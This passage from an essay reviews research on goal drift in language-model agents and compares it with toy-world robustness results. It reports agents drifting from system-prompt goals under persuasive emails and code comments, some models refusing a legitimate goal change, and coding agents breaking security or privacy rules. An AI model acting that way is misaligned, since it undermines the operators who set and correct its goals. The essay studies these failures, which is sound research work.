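Most toy agents have no model of their world and no stored goal, so the mechanism that lets an eater recover its shape probably isn't what keeps a planning system pursuing its goal. This is a strong objection to carrying over mechanisms from eaters and Lenia creatures, but it doesn't affect the definitions or most of the scores, which depend only on behaviour. Some toy agents are also more complex. The Sokoban network has a plan that researchers can read and rewrite, and the AI system in the Pluto thought experiment has its goal on a tape, much as a language-model agent has its goal in a prompt.

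The glider and Lenia experiments used survival as a proxy for the goal. Their results are hard to apply to a language-model agent, because its program usually keeps running whatever the agent does, so it would score close to 100% for survival. An experimenter can easily adapt the method by scoring progress towards a target outside the agent instead.

Life may also be far more fragile than our physics. Flint's readers disagreed about this when they discussed his smiley-face problem. One strongly expected that no pattern in Life could withstand random surroundings and thought that other cellular automata would be much less fragile. Another pointed out that information in Life travels no faster than a glider (at least across empty space), so an agent couldn't detect an approaching glider in time to build a defence. On Earth, we see a stone coming well before it hits us. Others thought a slow,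 reliable method of clearing debris would be enough, and later progress on clearing ash somewhat supports this view. If the pessimists are right, the definitions still hold, but failure rates in Life exaggerate the danger to agents elsewhere, and the lack of a known self-repairing pattern is little evidence about our world.

The most serious objection for AI safety is that random noise is very different from further training, persuasion or attack. Keeping three copies of a goal helps only if noise rarely changes two of them at once. If a persuasive message reaches all three copies and changes them all together 1% of the time, the goal changes 1% of the time and the copies give no protection. Toom's theorem likewise requires that many errors rarely occur together. Toy worlds can include adversaries, as Core War does, and an experimenter can search for the worst perturbation instead of drawing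 one at random. This improves the method of measurement, but the objection still applies to numbers obtained under random noise.

### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, also tested language-model agents directly for goal drift, the tendency to move away from an assigned goal over time. The agents managed a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives first, gave each agent the goal of either maximizing profits or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The perturbations were news articles and emails that favoured the other goal, along with distracting technical questions, and none of them directly instructed the agent to change its goal.

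Each run had an undisturbed baseline for comparison. If $\phi_b$ is the share of its available money that the baseline agent put into stocks that suit the goal, and $\phi_e$ is the share that the pressured agent put into them, then the drift score is

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

An agent that puts 60% into suitable stocks when its baseline put in 80% gets a drift score of 0.2. Arike and colleagues averaged the scores over 20 pairs of runs. Because they set negative differences to zero before averaging, random variation alone produces a positive average. If the shares invested in suitable stocks differed by 0.1 in a random direction in each pair, the average score would be about 0.05 without any drift.

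That bias is small compared with the measured drift. When the prompt simply stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was to maximize profits and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was to minimize emissions. When the prompt called it the agent's "one and only goal", every model drifted much less.

In another setting, the prompt told the agent to pursue profits temporarily, as a step towards its real goal of cutting emissions, and then switch back. A second score measured how much of the portfolio remained in the old stocks at the end, compared with the baseline. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never received a positive score for its purchases in 240 runs, some with profit phases of 64 steps, though in the hardest cases it failed to sell some of the old stocks. In general, the agents drifted more by keeping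 old stocks than by buying the wrong new ones.

Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with filler text of the same length, drift was mostly much lower, so distance from the prompt wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of replies replaced. They concluded that the agents tend to continue patterns in their own past behaviour, but called the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

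### Newer models and inherited drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. They scored the portfolio at each step by

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{\text{suitable investments} - \text{unsuitable investments}}{\text{total budget}}\right)$$

A score of zero means that all the money is in suitable stocks, and a score of one means that it is all in unsuitable ones. An agent that invested nothing would score 0.5, the same as one that split its money evenly, so a score near 0.5 may mean that the agent was inactive or had divided aims.

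Under the same kind of pressure, with the strongly worded prompt, every model except GPT-4o mini showed practically no drift in 30 steps. Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had them continue it for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. Models that reason at length before acting resisted drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini held consistently to the original goal. GPT-5 mini did so only when the prompt said explicitly that the agent must use its whole budget, including the stocks it already held.

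When the new models took over after a 32-step temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others correctly identified the goal they should now pursue and put new money into the right stocks, but they didn't sell the old ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, but it could also mean that the agents kept their goal and acted on only part of it.

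*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two failures that a single drift score can't separate. In commitment drift, the intention is missing from the agent's later context. In binding drift, the context still contains both the intention and the things it concerns, but the agent has lost the connection between them.

Menon and colleagues also tested whether agents would accept a legitimate change of goal. After the agents had spent 15 steps maximizing profits, the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make minimizing emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched, as did the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. In a separate test, the system prompt contained an instruction to pursue profits, and a user message right after it contained one to lower emissions. GPT-5.1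 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini models usually followed the user.

These results come from ten runs per condition, so even a perfect score doesn't rule out fairly frequent drift. A second environment, in which agents ranked emergency-room patients, had only five runs per condition. Most models recovered better there after taking over from GPT-4o mini, so inherited drift depends heavily on the task. The newest models tested are from 2025, and developers have released newer ones since.

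### Comments in the code

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row, with a rule in the system prompt that favoured one value over another. The rule might, for example, require the agent to skip a security check to make the program faster. The perturbation was a set of code comments containing arguments against the rule. These comments resemble embedded perturbations because the agent comes across them in the world it is working in.

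When the rule favoured speed and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini broke the rule in none of the ten runs at the start and in all of them by the ninth task. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it showed no such drift. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted strongly towards privacy but hardly at all away from it. Grok Code Fast 1, however, broke a rule that protected privacy when comments argued for more useful data.

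Whether GPT-5 mini's goal changed depends on what counts as its goal. If the goal was the rule in the prompt, the agent lost it. If it was the preference for security that the model had probably acquired in training, the goal persisted and the rule only disturbed it temporarily. CoinRun raises the same problem, since an agent that ignores the coin has lost its goal only if its goal was to reach the coin in the first place.

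Saebo and colleagues also suspect that in some cases the agents were failing to follow a rule rather than rejecting it. In one experiment, two of the models broke a rule more and more often even without any comments against it, and a second check for deliberate violations found none there.

### Does drift level off?

One might expect drift to keep growing as a conversation gets longer. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it settles around a stable level, rather as a disturbed system settles in its basin of attraction. They measured how far a model's probabilities for its next words diverged from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, which also saw the original goal. They describe the divergence $D_t$ at turn $t$ by

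$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t$$

Here $g_t$ is a systematic tendency to drift or return, $\eta_t$ is bounded noise, and $\delta_t$ is the effect of a reminder of the goal. If $g_t$ becomes negative when $D_t$ is large, it pulls the model back.

Dongre and colleagues looked for this pull by fitting the line $D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t$ and took a negative slope $b$ as evidence of it. The divergence then stops changing on average at the level $-a/b$. For the smallest Llama model, the estimate of this level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 when they added reminders at two points in the conversation.

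The negative slope is weak evidence of a restoring force. If $D_t$ were independent random noise around a fixed average, an unusually high value would normally be followed by a lower one, and the slope would be about −1 even though nothing was pulling the model back. Even a random walk tends to produce a negative slope in series of ten turns or so. The level of $D_t$ is also hard to interpret, because two models can word their replies differently while pursuing the same goal. The effect of reminders is more convincing, since a separate model judging the replies also gave higher scores when there were reminders, but in some cases drift resumed afterwards.

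### Comparison with the toy worlds

The toy studies weren't designed to predict the behaviour of language models, but some of their results suggest what to expect:

| Toy-world result | Expectation for language-model agents | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The pole-balancing automaton coped much worse with damage at unfamiliar times | Resistance to one kind of pressure may not extend to another | Menon and colleagues' models resisted emails and news but often inherited drift |
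| Extra copies protect a stored goal | Repeating the goal should help | Reminders usually helped in Dongre and colleagues' experiments |
| Retrained maze agents kept some attraction to their first goal | An earlier goal should leave traces | Many agents kept the old stocks after a switch |
| Robustness and retargetability may conflict | Agents that resist pressure should be slow to accept a new goal | True of the standard Sonnet 4.5, false of GPT-5.1 |

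The findings fit the first three expectations, but they only weakly support carrying over the toy results, because common sense would have suggested the same. The mechanisms also differ. The maze agents kept traces of their old goal in their weights, whereas the fund managers' weights never changed during a run. Reminders also work differently from Toom's voting, because the original prompt was still intact and needed no repair. The agent failed in how it used the prompt. Binding drift has a closer parallel in the simulation of Gács's automaton, where the addresses sometimes came back in the right order but in the wrong place, so a stored goal would have been read from the wrong cells.

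GPT-5.1 is the most informative case for the suspected conflict between robustness and retargetability. It kept its goal despite emails, contrary user messages and another model's drift, but changed it at once when the system prompt changed. This is what one would expect of an agent that accepts a new goal only through a particular channel. It suggests that an agent can be both robust and retargetable when pressure and legitimate changes arrive by different routes. An attacker who could rewrite the system prompt could presumably redirect the same agent easily.

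A glider's survival rate and the error thresholds in Toom's and Gács's theorems have no counterpart in these studies, because nobody damaged the agents' memory at random. The models' weights lay outside the simulated fund and the codebase, so nothing in those worlds could alter them, just as nothing on a gridworld's map can alter the program that moves the agent. The agents also could not rewrite their own goals, whereas Everitt and colleagues' ideal agents could. Arike and colleagues point out that they studied only goals given in a prompt, and that goals acquired in training might behave differently.

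Scores are hard to compare even among language-model studies. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), testers have no standard criterion for whether an agent has kept its goal, although several papers have proposed one. Detecting drift while an agent is still working is even harder because, as *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes, drift builds gradually from actions that each look plausible.
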